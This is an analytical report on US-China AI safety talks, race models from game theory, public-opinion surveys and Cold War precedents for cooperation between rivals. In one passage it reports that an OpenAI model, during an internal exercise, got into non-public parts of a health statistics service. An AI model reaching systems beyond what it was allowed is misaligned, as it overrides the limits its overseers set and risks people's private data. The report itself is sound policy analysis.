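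This approach suits precautions that a government would want to take anyway. A country that learns how to detect a dangerous skill in a model is safer even if its rival ignores the lesson. But the approach does not suit precautions that put a country at a disadvantage unless its rival takes them too. If each government feared falling behind if it delayed a powerful model for six months of tests, neither would delay on its own, and they would need a binding agreement with some way to check compliance. MacCarthy and Schonander accept that limits on releases might follow once trust has grown, but do not explain how exchanges that leave out the main conflicts would build that much trust.

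Others want more from the start. Triolo hopes for a crisis mechanism with agreed limits on AI-enabled hacking, biological weapons and military escalation. Chris McGuire, who worked in the Biden administration, wants agreements that place some limits on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. He would keep chip controls out of the talks and thinks tightening them need not prevent cooperation on safety. China has little reason to accept limits that would bind it more tightly while the chip controls stay in place.

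Samm Sacks, a China specialist now at Johns Hopkins University, said in an Associated Press story before the Washington summit that the two presidents only had to "create political space" by admitting that AI endangers both countries. On this view, even an empty dialogue is useful because it lets officials and scientists in both countries discuss AI's dangers with each other without seeming disloyal. The Cox report did the opposite in 1999, when it made contact politically dangerous for the weapons laboratories.

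One reason to doubt the talks is that they could help Beijing. Chinese officials could use them to press for relief from chip controls, to learn from American testing methods what the best models can do, or to appear responsible while their companies copy American systems. This worry has some support, since the discussion in Geneva did turn to trade. But American officials can decide what to disclose, as American laboratories did with nuclear security. American companies also increasingly use Chinese models, so Americans would gain directly if Chinese developers tested those models better.

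The other doubt is whether the talks amount to much. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the Washington summit produced no major breakthroughs. In May, specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* had already found the promise of the new channels uncertain. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, answered that the emphasis on working-level contacts could make the relationship more durable. He may be right, but so far there has been little such contact to judge. Proving the doubters wrong would take a published procedure, a named office on each side or a first exchange of test results.

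### Did the race narrative crowd out safety work?

The United States and China have talked about AI despite the tension between them. Nearly every official step in these talks took place within weeks of a hostile American measure.

| Talks | American measure around the same time |
|---|---|
| Bletchley Park and San Francisco, November 2023 | tighter chip controls, October 17, 2023 |
| Geneva, May 14, 2024 | higher tariffs on Chinese chips and electric cars, announced the same day |
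| Lima, November 16, 2024 | tighter chip controls, December 2, 2024 |
| Beijing, May 13–15, 2026 | sanctions on Chinese companies and a memo accusing China of stealing AI |
| Washington, September 23–25, 2026 | security agencies' accusation of industrial-scale copying, September 8 |
| Shenzhen, November 19, 2026 | new license rule for data center chips, in effect the same day |

This shows that chip controls and safety talks can coexist. Berkowitz reads the September agreement as an acknowledgment that China is serious competition, so fear of China may have helped the talks.

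The table cannot show how much more the two governments would have done without the rivalry. Because it is built from meetings, it also omits 2025, when relations were at their worst and no such talks took place. The talks have followed the general state of relations more closely than the state of the chip controls, just as joint spaceflight in the 1970s depended on détente. Four of the six steps took place at meetings between the two presidents, and a fifth included one, so the work depends heavily on the two men's schedules and moods.

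Trade officials now run the talks. Bessent and his Chinese counterparts meet often, have their presidents' attention and can get an AI item onto a summit's list of results. But they are not specialists in testing models, and they are bargaining over tariffs at the same time. If the trade truce collapses, the AI dialogue could end with it, even if neither side has a complaint about AI. Relying so narrowly on trade officials is an organizational choice, and rivalry over AI does not obviously explain it.

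The absence of any limits on development is better evidence of crowding out, because Trump himself gave the race as his reason for avoiding them. After the September summit, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. He had earlier argued that regulation would let China overtake the United States. Limits on development are also the subject on which an agreement with China would be most useful, since each country's excuse for not slowing down is that the other would go on.

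Neither government is known to have offered the other a limit on AI development, so the limits Trump rejected were a general idea that came mainly from scientists and from companies such as Anthropic. His administration also opposes AI regulation by American states and by the G20, and it would probably have resisted joint limits for that reason alone. China has called for keeping AI under human control but has not said publicly which of its own models it would be willing to delay.

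## What race models and survey experiments show about rivalry and safety

A country that delays a new technology to test it may lose to a rival that doesn't. Game theorists have built models of this choice to work out when a race makes the winner careless. Survey researchers have studied whether talk of a race changes what ordinary people want their government to do.

### A race in which safety costs speed

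*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is given a random capability between zero and some upper limit, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works is equal to the team's safety level, and if the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster.

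A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and every team gets 0 after a disaster. If a rival wins and its AI works, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity" toward that rival. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. When the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety in equilibrium equals its lead over the second team, divided by enmity, with a maximum of 1.

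Suppose Northland has a capability of 1.0, Southland has 0.7, and enmity is 0.5. Northland's lead is 0.3, so it chooses a safety level of 0.6 and scores 0.4. Southland can beat that score only by cutting its own safety level to just under 0.3. It would then have about a 30 percent chance of a payoff of 1, which is worth 0.3. If it lets Northland win, it has a 60 percent chance of a payoff of 0.5, which is also worth 0.3, so it gains nothing by cutting its safety. But if Northland chose a safety level of 0.8, Southland could win with a safety level of almost 0.5. Winning would then be worth almost 0.5 to Southland and losing only 0.4, so Northland can't be that careful without losing the race.

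| Northland's lead | Enmity | Northland's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 90% |

In the model, a closer contest and greater hostility both make the winner less careful. The percentages are not forecasts. They are so high because the model assumes that every added bit of safety slows development by the same amount and that the slightest lead guarantees victory. Many real precautions, such as checking that a test computer is disconnected from the internet, take almost no time.

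### When knowing more is dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams can be more dangerous when they know more. The table shows results from their formulas for two teams, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have. The higher the upper limit on capability, the more skill matters relative to cutting corners.

| Enmity | Upper limit on capability | Chance of disaster if no team knows any capability, even its own | If each knows only its own | If each knows both |
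|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks only if it is weak, so a careless team can win only if both teams are weak. If each team also knows its rival's capability, two strong teams will cut corners whenever they find that they are close in capability. This makes shared knowledge more dangerous than private knowledge in the first row, but it is safer in the second row, where enmity is lower and skill matters less.

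Because research involves luck, the slightest lead would rarely decide a real race. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) therefore models a race in which the team with the lower score sometimes wins. This happens less often as a parameter called decisiveness rises. A team with a lead of 0.2 wins 55 percent of the time when decisiveness is 1, 77 percent at 6, and 98 percent at 20. In the paper's main illustration, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. When decisiveness is low, luck matters a lot, so cutting corners gains a country little, and a country that learns it is far behind may stop trying to win.

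Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races in which either side's experiments, not just the winner's, can cause a disaster. Both sides then take fewer precautions, because each side's caution slows it down as much as before but now removes only part of the danger.

Emery-Xu and colleagues apply their model to the missile gap. In their account, Khrushchev boasted about his missiles, hoping the Americans would think they were too far behind to compete. But he offered no proof, and the Americans built more missiles because they feared they were behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the United States might not have built more if the Soviet Union had backed up its claims. That is hard to believe, since Sputnik proved Soviet ability and the United States responded by speeding up. They explain Sputnik as a case of two close rivals learning that they were close. Yet they class the missile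 race as one with a large gap, even though the Soviet Union used the same type of rocket for both. Their model is also about how carefully a country develops a weapon, while the missile gap was mostly about how many it built.

The atomic bomb fits the model better. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American and British governments could see how extra effort would bring a bomb closer. The United States then spent heavily and continued despite some scientists' safety concerns. But it had also entered the war by then, which would have encouraged haste and secrecy anyway.

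### How safer techniques can add to the danger

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) modeled a race between two countries over many rounds. In each round, a country can wait, deploy the most powerful version of the technology it can build, or, if it knows enough, deploy a weaker version it understands better. The more powerful version is more likely to win the race but also to cause a disaster that hurts both countries. A country's knowledge may improve between rounds, and once it has mastered the technology, it can deploy it without risk.

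In one of their examples, enmity is low and one country is ahead. If the most powerful version has a 21 percent chance of causing a disaster each time a country deploys it, both countries can be content to wait. If engineers reduce this chance to 16 percent, waiting is no longer an equilibrium, and both countries deploy immediately. By the model's formulas, the chance that the race ends in disaster then rises from about 4 percent to about 17 percent. Further improvements would reduce it again.

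This is a warning against sharing safety techniques as a form of cooperation, but it applies only when danger has been holding governments back. If they would deploy the technology anyway, making it safer helps. Stafford and colleagues find that better safety techniques are more likely to reduce the total risk when enmity is high, because bitter rivals are already accepting the danger. This supports the American decision in 1962 to tell Soviet officials about locks for nuclear weapons, since the Soviet Union was going to deploy the weapons with or without locks.

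Stafford and colleagues also find that a close race can be safer than one in which a rival is somewhat behind. When enmity is high, a capable country that is somewhat behind may gamble because it sees no other way to win, and it becomes more careful if it catches up. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025), a review of 43 works, summarizes this model as showing that closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous, but that is true only when enmity is moderate or the country behind is too weak to have much chance of winning. A policy of keeping a rival slightly behind could therefore make the rival more reckless.

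### Two kinds of game

Rivals can fail to cooperate because each would gain by cheating, or because each fears that the other will cheat. Game theorists call the first situation a prisoner's dilemma and the second an assurance game. In the tables below, Northland and Southland each decide whether to test a new system fully or rush it out. The first number in each cell is the result's value to Northland, and the second is its value to Southland.

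**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | Southland tests | Southland rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Northland tests | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Northland rushes | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, Northland does better by rushing, whatever Southland does. If Southland tests, rushing gives Northland 4 instead of 3. If Southland rushes, rushing gives Northland 1 instead of 0. The same is true for Southland, so both rush and get 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if they both tested. Each would rush even if it were certain the other would test. The countries need an agreement that penalizes cheating, and a way to detect it.

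**Assurance game**

| | Southland tests | Southland rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Northland tests | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Northland rushes | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

In the assurance game, Northland would rather test if Southland tests, because it values a safe result more than a win. With these numbers, testing is the better choice if Northland thinks the chance that Southland will test is more than two in three. Below that, rushing is better. If Northland puts the chance at 70 percent, it tests. If a newspaper story lowers its estimate to 60 percent, it rushes, even if the story is false. Southland may then see Northland rushing and do the same.

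The game two governments are playing depends on what each expects to happen if it wins. A government that expects to control whatever it builds may prefer to rush while its rival waits, as in the prisoner's dilemma. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that a race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. If both governments accepted such arguments, they would be closer to an assurance game. But each would have to believe that the other accepted them, and neither can observe what the other wants.

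The more detailed models can also produce this kind of uncertainty. Stafford and colleagues found cases in which each country holds back if, and only if, it expects the other to do so. The same material conditions can then lead to either caution or recklessness, depending on what the countries expect of each other.

*An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguishes the risks of an actual AI race from the risks of talking about one. It warns that developers might cut corners on safety and governance, and that conflict might become more likely. Game theory makes the argument about race talk more precise. In an assurance game, such talk can do harm on its own by making each side expect the other to rush. In a prisoner's dilemma, it does much less harm, since both sides would have rushed anyway. The argument assumes that governments believe what they hear, and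 a government with good intelligence about its rival might ignore the rhetoric.

### The 2018 experiment

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested whether messages about a race affect public opinion. They surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2018 for GovAI, a research group then at Oxford. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes the experiment. Everyone read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. One group read nothing more. The others were randomly assigned to one of three longer messages:

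- The nationalist message said that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead, and quoted a leaked official memo about China's "21st Century Manhattan Project."
- The war-risk message said that the two countries might rush to deploy military systems they could not control, and quoted Elon Musk on the danger of a third world war.
- The common-humanity message gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking, who also said that researchers could create AI "for the good of the world."

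Participants then said whether they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, even if this made the arms race worse. They also said whether they agreed that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages. The table shows the share who agreed with each statement, using figures from GovAI's *Appendix B*.

| Message | People | Invest more in military AI | Cooperate with China |
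|---|---|---|---|
| None | 510 | 49% | 49% |
| Nationalist | 505 | 48% | 46% |
| War risk | 493 | 46% | 50% |
| Common humanity | 492 | 50% | 51% |

The only clear effect Zhang and Dafoe found was that the war-risk message reduced support for military investment. They describe this as a 27 percent drop, but the share of people who agreed fell by only about three percentage points. The 27 percent figure is probably a proportional fall in the average score on a scale from −2 to 2, which dropped from about 0.62 to 0.43 among people who gave an opinion. Because they tested three messages on two questions, one clear effect could have been luck. In GovAI (2019), they called their findings "more suggestive than conclusive."

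The nationalist message did not increase support for military spending. This is some evidence that race rhetoric does not easily move the public, but the comparison group had also just read that an arms race was beginning. The experiment therefore measured only the added effect of a longer message, so it is still unclear what people would have thought if nobody had mentioned a race.

Many people also saw no conflict between cooperating with China and investing more in the military. Respondents' answers to the two questions were almost unrelated, and 29 percent of those who wanted cooperation also wanted more military investment. In practice, cooperation may require giving up some military plans, and people who have not considered this may change their minds when they do.

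### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

The 2018 results are old, and American attitudes toward China have since changed. Responsible Statecraft reports that Gallup found favorable views of China rose 19 percentage points between 2023 and 2026. In a Chicago Council and Ipsos poll, 53 percent of Americans wanted to improve relations and cooperate with China, while 44 percent wanted to limit its power.

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Participants chose between pairs of invented proposals for AI rules, each of which randomly favored safety or innovation, government or company control, and national or international rules. Because these features varied independently, the experiment could measure how much each one affected people's choices. Proposals that put safety first were 12 percentage points more likely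 to be chosen than those that put innovation first. Proposals for international rules were only about three points more likely to be chosen than those for national rules, though the gap was larger for military AI.

The two leading AI powers were the exceptions on international rules. Chinese participants preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. Americans strongly preferred safety to innovation, but in China this preference was too weak to distinguish from chance. These results are somewhat discouraging for a US-China agreement. But the proposals did not specify a rival or what each country would give up, and someone who wants national rules might still accept a narrow agreement on accidents.

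Answers to polls that mention China vary with the question. RAND published *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, but in a June 2026 survey by Pew Research Center (2026), only 43 percent of Americans called it extremely or very important for the United States to lead in AI. The share was 54 percent among Republicans and 34 percent among Democrats. Three times as many respondents in the Pew survey thought China was ahead as thought the United States was, although tests of released models show the opposite, and many were unsure. Believing that a rival is ahead evidently does not make most people think that leading is very important.

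Voters usually favor safety over a technological lead when pollsters make them choose. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found in April 2026 that most American voters preferred stricter rules even if the country might lose its lead. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reported in March on a poll for a coalition of artists and other creative workers, which also found more support for safeguards than for technological leadership over China. These results do not necessarily contradict RAND's, because people who say that leadership is important may still be unwilling to give up safety for it.

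Support for a policy can depend as much on the alternative a pollster offers as on the policy itself. In June 2026, AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters about banning local data centers. Support for a ban was 57 percent when the alternative was data centers with no AI rules, but 38 percent when it was data centers with safeguards. The institute campaigns on AI policy and recruited its participants from online panels, so the exact percentages may be off. But the choice of participants is less likely to explain the 19-point difference, because that came from changing the question.

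There is much less evidence about agreements with China. The AI Policy Institute found that 55 percent of voters supported coordinating AI standards and 26 percent opposed it, but it asked about coordination with allies rather than China. Most voters in both parties also supported export controls against adversaries. *Americans favor cooperation with China despite Washington's tough approach* (2026), from the Chinese American organization Committee of 100, reports that only 23 percent of adults wanted a broad ban on Chinese students and researchers coming to the United States to do research.

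The Republican-aligned America's New Majority Project came closer to testing race rhetoric. It asked people how fast the United States should develop AI, had them consider the threat of China becoming the world leader, and asked again. The share who wanted development as fast as possible rose by 14 points to 33 percent. This suggests a direct warning can change some minds, but the poll had no comparison group, and people who answer the same question twice may guess what the pollster wants. The same poll found that 74 percent did not trust China's Communist Party to comply with an agreement limiting AI. These people could still support an agreement, but they would probably want verification first.

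### From public opinion to official decisions

Polls can show politicians that an agreement with China need not be unpopular. Public pressure has sometimes helped safety agreements, as alarm about fallout helped the 1963 test ban. But poll answers are poor predictors of what an official will do in a negotiation or a crisis, because respondents do not have to decide whether a particular text is safe to sign, have seen no secret intelligence about China, and may not care enough about AI to base their vote on it.

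Officials' preferences may also differ from the public's. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high incomes, university educations and professional or managerial jobs favored safety over innovation less strongly than others did. Most policymakers come from this group, though they make up only a small part of it.

For *Under Pressure*, Cerny and Truex (2024) interviewed more than fifty American foreign policy professionals and surveyed nearly 500. Views on China varied widely, but many participants described groupthink or "hawkflation," a tendency to sound tougher than they otherwise would. About a quarter of those surveyed reported instances of professional pressure. Some officials may therefore be in an assurance game with their own colleagues, in which each would argue for cooperation if enough others did so first. Neither a public poll nor a model that treats each government as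 a single player could detect this.

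## Which features went with cooperation and which with its loss

American officials told the Soviet Union about locks for nuclear weapons in 1962 and agreed to an AI incident channel with China in 2026, even though many of their colleagues were alarmed about the same rival each time. But alarm also helped stop plans for a joint Moon landing in 1963 and end an exchange between weapons laboratories in 1999.

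The Moon race needs three rows in the table because the two governments tried three kinds of joint work, with different results. Joint work counts as blocked if one side refused or ended it, delayed if agreement came years later than the negotiators hoped, narrow if it went ahead with much less than its proposers wanted, and flourishing if it did roughly what its planners intended. The other columns follow these rules:

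- Racing: the rival was then making about the effort that alarmed people attributed to it.
- Checkable: outsiders could measure the gap without taking the rival's word for it.
- Estimators gained: the people who supplied the alarming figures stood to get money, contracts or office from them.
- Relation: allies had a defense treaty, and adversaries were preparing to fight each other.
- Harm to both: an accident in one country could hurt people in the other.
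- Low disclosure: neither side had to reveal much that would help the other compete or fight.
- Leaders; vote: how many of the two national leaders backed the work, and whether it needed a special vote in Congress.
- Channel: the institutions that would do the work already met regularly.

| Joint work | Outcome | Racing | Checkable | Estimators gained | Relation | Harm to both | Low disclosure | Leaders; vote | Channel |
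|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile gap: test-ban talks, 1958–61 | delayed | no | no | yes | adversary | yes | no | both; yes | no |
| Moon race: data exchange, from 1962 | narrow | from 1964 | partly | unclear | adversary | no | yes | both; no | no |
| Moon race: joint landing, 1963 | blocked | no | partly | unclear | adversary | no | no | one; yes | yes |
| After the Moon race: Apollo-Soyuz, 1970–75 | flourished | no | yes | no alarm | adversary | no | yes | both; no | yes |
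| Fifth Generation, 1981–93 | none on offer | no | yes | yes | ally | no | – | – | – |
| Chip dispute: emissions pledge, 1999 | flourished | no longer | yes | yes | ally | yes | yes | industry heads; no | yes |
| Nuclear safety agreements with Moscow, 1962–72 | flourished | yes | yes | unclear | adversary | yes | yes | both; no | partly |
| US-China laboratory exchange, 1994–99 | blocked | no | partly | unclear | neither | yes | yes | neither; no | no |
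| US-China AI talks, 2023–26 | narrow so far | partly | partly | yes | adversary | yes | yes | both; no | yes |

Some entries are debatable. The joint landing counts as blocked even though the Soviet Union had not accepted it, and the agreements with Moscow include one on nuclear accidents that the two governments seem to have barely used.

### Races, gaps and estimates

Whether the rival was really racing made little difference. In 1960 the Soviet Union was building far fewer missiles than Americans feared, but the test-ban talks still suffered. In 1963 it had no approved plan to land anyone on the Moon, but Congress still barred a joint landing. The nuclear safety agreements came mostly in years when the Soviet Union was trying to catch up in missiles. Governments act on what they believe about a rival, so a false alarm can do as much harm as a true one. A real race matters more when cooperating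 would mean sharing the prize, as it would have with a joint landing.

Being able to check the size of the gap between rivals seems to have helped cooperation. The U-2 flight that wrecked the 1960 Paris summit was sent partly to look for Soviet missiles that the United States could not count. Once satellites had shown how many there were, the United States and the Soviet Union signed four safety agreements in ten years. But this is the only case where uncertainty about the gap clearly damaged joint work. In the other cases, what people could check affected government spending more than cooperation, and sometimes it did not affect spending either. Western governments overreacted to Japan's Fifth Generation computer project even though foreigners could visit its institute and ask what it was doing.

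Somebody gained from the alarm in every scare where the record is clear enough to tell, so this feature cannot distinguish the successes from the failures. It doesn't identify false alarms either, since American chipmakers profited from their complaints about Japan's market share even though their figures were right.

### Enemies and shared dangers

Being allies did not help much either. The United States made more working safety agreements with the Soviet Union, its most dangerous enemy, than with anyone else in the table, while the chip consortium Sematech turned away a company from Japan, an American ally. Whether relations were improving mattered more than whether the countries were allies, at least for large projects. Apollo-Soyuz needed the détente of the early 1970s, but scientists kept trading medical data whether relations were good or bad.

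A shared danger explains why governments propose joint work better than whether that work lasts. Fallout, crashed bombers and colliding warships each led to an agreement with Moscow. The laboratory exchange also addressed a shared danger, since stolen Chinese nuclear material could have ended up anywhere, but it collapsed. The exchange of space data survived even though a failed Soviet capsule posed no danger to Americans.

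Danger may protect cooperation only when people can see it. Newspapers had reported on islanders sick from fallout and on hydrogen bombs lost in Spain, but in 1999 few Americans had ever thought about how China guarded its plutonium. The dangers of AI became easier to see in 2026. EconoTimes reports that during an internal exercise in June, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service, although the company found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's records. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the September agreement followed weeks of growing calls for stricter regulation.

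### What each side had to reveal

How much each side had to reveal best matches whether the rivals cooperated. In the test-ban talks of 1958 to 1961, a ban on underground tests meant letting foreign inspectors near Soviet secrets, and the negotiators never resolved that problem. In 1963 they left underground tests out and finished a treaty in less than two weeks. A joint moon landing, which never took place, would have required the two countries to combine rockets and spacecraft, whereas the Apollo-Soyuz engineers only needed to know how the two ships would dock.

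Cases outside the table mostly fit the same pattern. Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal for mutual overflights failed in 1955, but a treaty of the same name succeeded in 1992 on tighter terms. As *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes, the aircraft could carry only certified sensors with a fixed resolution, and the country below could inspect the plane first or supply its own. The end of the Cold War must also have helped. The United States left the treaty in 2020.

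The laboratory exchange is the exception, since it revealed little and still collapsed once contact itself became politically dangerous. So low disclosure may be close to necessary for joint work between rivals, but it is not enough.

Knowing what rivals shared can bias judgments about what was easy to share, but some people made those judgments in advance. In January 1964, NASA's planners ranked possible projects with the Soviet Union partly by what each would expose. They put data exchanges first, and those exchanges lasted.

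### Leaders, legislators and channels

Support from both leaders helps most with large or visible projects. Nixon and the Soviet premier signed the agreement for the joint flight themselves. The laboratory exchange was the laboratory directors' idea, so it had no patron powerful enough to defend it when the accusations came.

Congress is the greatest threat to cooperation that needs its money or its vote. It barred a joint Moon landing within three months of Kennedy's speech, and it has restricted NASA's dealings with China since 2011. But the Senate did approve the 1963 test ban. The hotline and the Incidents at Sea agreement did not need a vote in Congress. A congressional committee also helped to end the laboratory exchange by making accusations, without holding a vote.

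In every row, the work that both leaders backed and that needed no vote survived, if the heads of the chip associations count as leaders. All the other work was blocked or delayed. This pattern is partly a coincidence, because the test ban needed a Senate vote but was delayed by disputes over inspection and a spy plane, which had nothing to do with the Senate.

An existing channel makes joint work easier to start or restart. NASA and the Soviet Academy had been dealing with each other for eight years when they began to plan a joint flight. According to Global Times, the AI dialogue began within trade consultations that were already in their eighth round. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) similarly argues from the history of nuclear locks that a track record between specialists is valuable. But a channel does little to protect joint work from determined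 opponents. Dryden and Blagonravov were still in contact when Congress acted against the joint landing.

### Chance and hindsight

The table has eight rows with an outcome to explain and eight features that might explain it. If delayed work counts as lost and narrow work as saved, low disclosure matches the outcome in seven of the eight rows. If coin tosses had decided each yes or no in the feature columns, a given column would have about a 7 percent chance of matching at least seven outcomes or running opposite to at least seven. The chance that at least one of the eight columns would do so is about 44 percent. A good fit in this table is therefore weak evidence by itself.

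The better evidence for low disclosure is what people did and said at the time. Soviet negotiators objected to inspectors, Soviet scientists withheld descriptions of their instruments, and a Chinese institute declined seismic work partly because the data might reveal the power of past explosions. Their reasons were stated or obvious, and this evidence doesn't depend on how many cases are in the table.

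The features also tend to occur together. Work that reveals little is usually small and cheap, so it needs no vote and attracts few opponents. The cases cannot show how much of its survival came from protecting secrets and how much from being too minor to attack. Hindsight also affects the entries, because anyone who knows that the exchange of space data lasted can easily say that the data were harmless.

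### What AI safety work would give away

Bucknall and colleagues have tried to judge the risks of disclosure in AI before it happens. They list four risks of doing technical safety research with a rival. The research might make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways. It might help the rival more than one's own side. It might expose secrets outside AI, such as a power grid's weak points. Or it might give the rival a chance to do damage, for example by hiding a flaw in software both countries use.

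They applied these risks to four areas and found that research on verification and the writing of common protocols were less risky than shared infrastructure and evaluations, which test what a model can do and how safely it behaves. They did not weigh the benefits, so an area they rated low-risk is not necessarily worth much effort. The four areas only partly match what the United States and China are discussing, so it is useful to apply the test separately to incident warnings, evaluation methods, verification tools and limits on development.

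Bucknall and colleagues classify standards for reporting incidents as protocols. Two governments that agree on what counts as an AI incident reveal little, because they are mostly writing down what both already know. A warning reveals more, because the rival learns that a model failed and perhaps how. But the sender decides what to include, and could name the affected computers and the repair without describing the model. Shared criteria would also make either government less likely to mistake an accident for an attack.

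**Evaluation methods.** Some evaluations are safe to share, such as tests of whether a model makes false or biased statements. Tests of hacking or weapons skills are more sensitive, since writing good questions requires expert knowledge. The techniques testers use to draw out a model's best performance can also help a developer improve its product. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step," which raised scores on many tasks and was later built into some developers' systems. A rival can also use a test as a goal when developing its own models.

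Two countries could avoid much of this by working on the reliability of tests instead of their contents. For instance, a model may score well on a test only because the questions were in its training data, and every tester would benefit from better ways to detect this. The countries could also share the software that runs the tests while keeping the dangerous questions private. EconoTimes reports a similar suggestion from Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thinks cooperation might start with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive.

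**Verification tools** would show, for example, how much computing power a country used to train a model. Rivals have a reason to design them together, because neither will trust a tool that the other built alone. American and Soviet scientists did something similar in 1988, when they measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiment. One side might plant a hidden flaw that lets it fake compliance, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying people to find such flaws.

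Verification tools would be harder to use than to design. An inspector counting chips in a data center would also see its security systems, and many technical methods that might replace inspectors are still immature. Rivals can therefore share research on verification even when verification itself would reveal too much.

**Limits on development.** Limits on development, which Bucknall and colleagues do not assess, would be the hardest kind of cooperation to agree on. A country that agrees not to train or release a model above some level gives up speed, which is what both governments think they are competing over. It would also have to let its rival check its data centers. These concessions would seem smaller to a government that feared a rushed system more than losing, as in the assurance game, but neither government has said that it does.

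### Negotiating from strength

Some Americans think the United States should secure its lead before it negotiates. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed an "entente strategy," in which a coalition of democracies would gain a clear advantage in AI, then share the benefits with more and more countries in return for their support. The reasoning is that a rival with no hope of winning has more reason to accept terms, and that a country with a comfortable lead can give up some of it for the sake of safety.

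Writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz separates this case into four claims:

1. AI could give one country a decisive strategic advantage, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom for enough superiority to dominate the world.
2. It would be good for the United States to have that advantage.
3. The United States could get it soon enough to justify the investment.
4. Trying to get it would be the best policy even after rivals reacted.

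Advocates usually argue for the last claim and assume the others. Mateusz mainly doubts the third. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still could not get the political results it wanted. If AI made it much stronger than China but not dominant, the two countries might end up in something like the nuclear standoff, with better weapons and no settlement. Those wars are an imperfect comparison because the United States was trying to remake governments, and stopping a rival's AI program might be easier. But it is fair to ask what the leading country would do with its lead, and Mateusz finds that most advocates do not say.

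The historical cases partly support the idea. The United States was well ahead in missiles when it agreed to the hotline and the test ban, and it had won the Moon race before it flew a joint mission with the Soviet Union. American chipmakers had recovered before they joined the emissions pledge. Kennedy made a similar argument when he defended his joint Moon proposal to Congress.

Limits on weapons are a harder test of cooperation, and the record is bad. In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan. It would give up its bombs once inspections were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, rejected the plan, and tested its own bomb in August 1949. American superiority in the early 1960s led to a Soviet build-up. The two countries first agreed to limit long-range missiles in 1972,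 after the Soviet Union had caught up.

A lead has been compatible with safety measures that place little burden on the weaker country. It has not led to limits, because the weaker country sees limits as a way to keep it weak. Chinese officials reacted this way in September when Amodei called for both a slower pace and tight chip controls. Japan did give in to American pressure over chips, but unlike China, it relied on the United States for its defense.

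Time is also short. Four years of atomic monopoly were not enough to reach an agreement, and the American lead in AI may be only a few months. A country that is ahead also doesn't always want to negotiate. In September, for example, Trump gave the American lead as a reason not to open up the technology. Waiting for a bigger lead is therefore a poor reason to put off measures that rivals have accepted from each other before, though this doesn't mean that the United States must give up its lead to get an agreement on safety.

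### Where AI has no precedent

Private companies lead in AI. The governments that negotiated over missiles owned them and knew how many they had, whereas a government today may learn about a dangerous model from the company that built it. Private companies also made the memory chips of the 1980s, but nobody expected those chips to be used to break into a hospital's computers. Companies can sometimes agree faster than governments, as the chipmakers did on emissions and OpenAI and China's Zhipu did at the Seoul summit. However, a government can keep its promises about AI only to the extent that it controls its companies.

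Software is also easy to copy. This helps joint safety work, since one laboratory can send another a testing program, but it makes limits much harder to check. Satellites could count missile silos, whereas a trained model fits on a few storage drives. Large data centers are AI's closest equivalent to silos, so most ideas for verification focus on chips and computing power. Such checks would not catch someone who altered a model that was already free to download.

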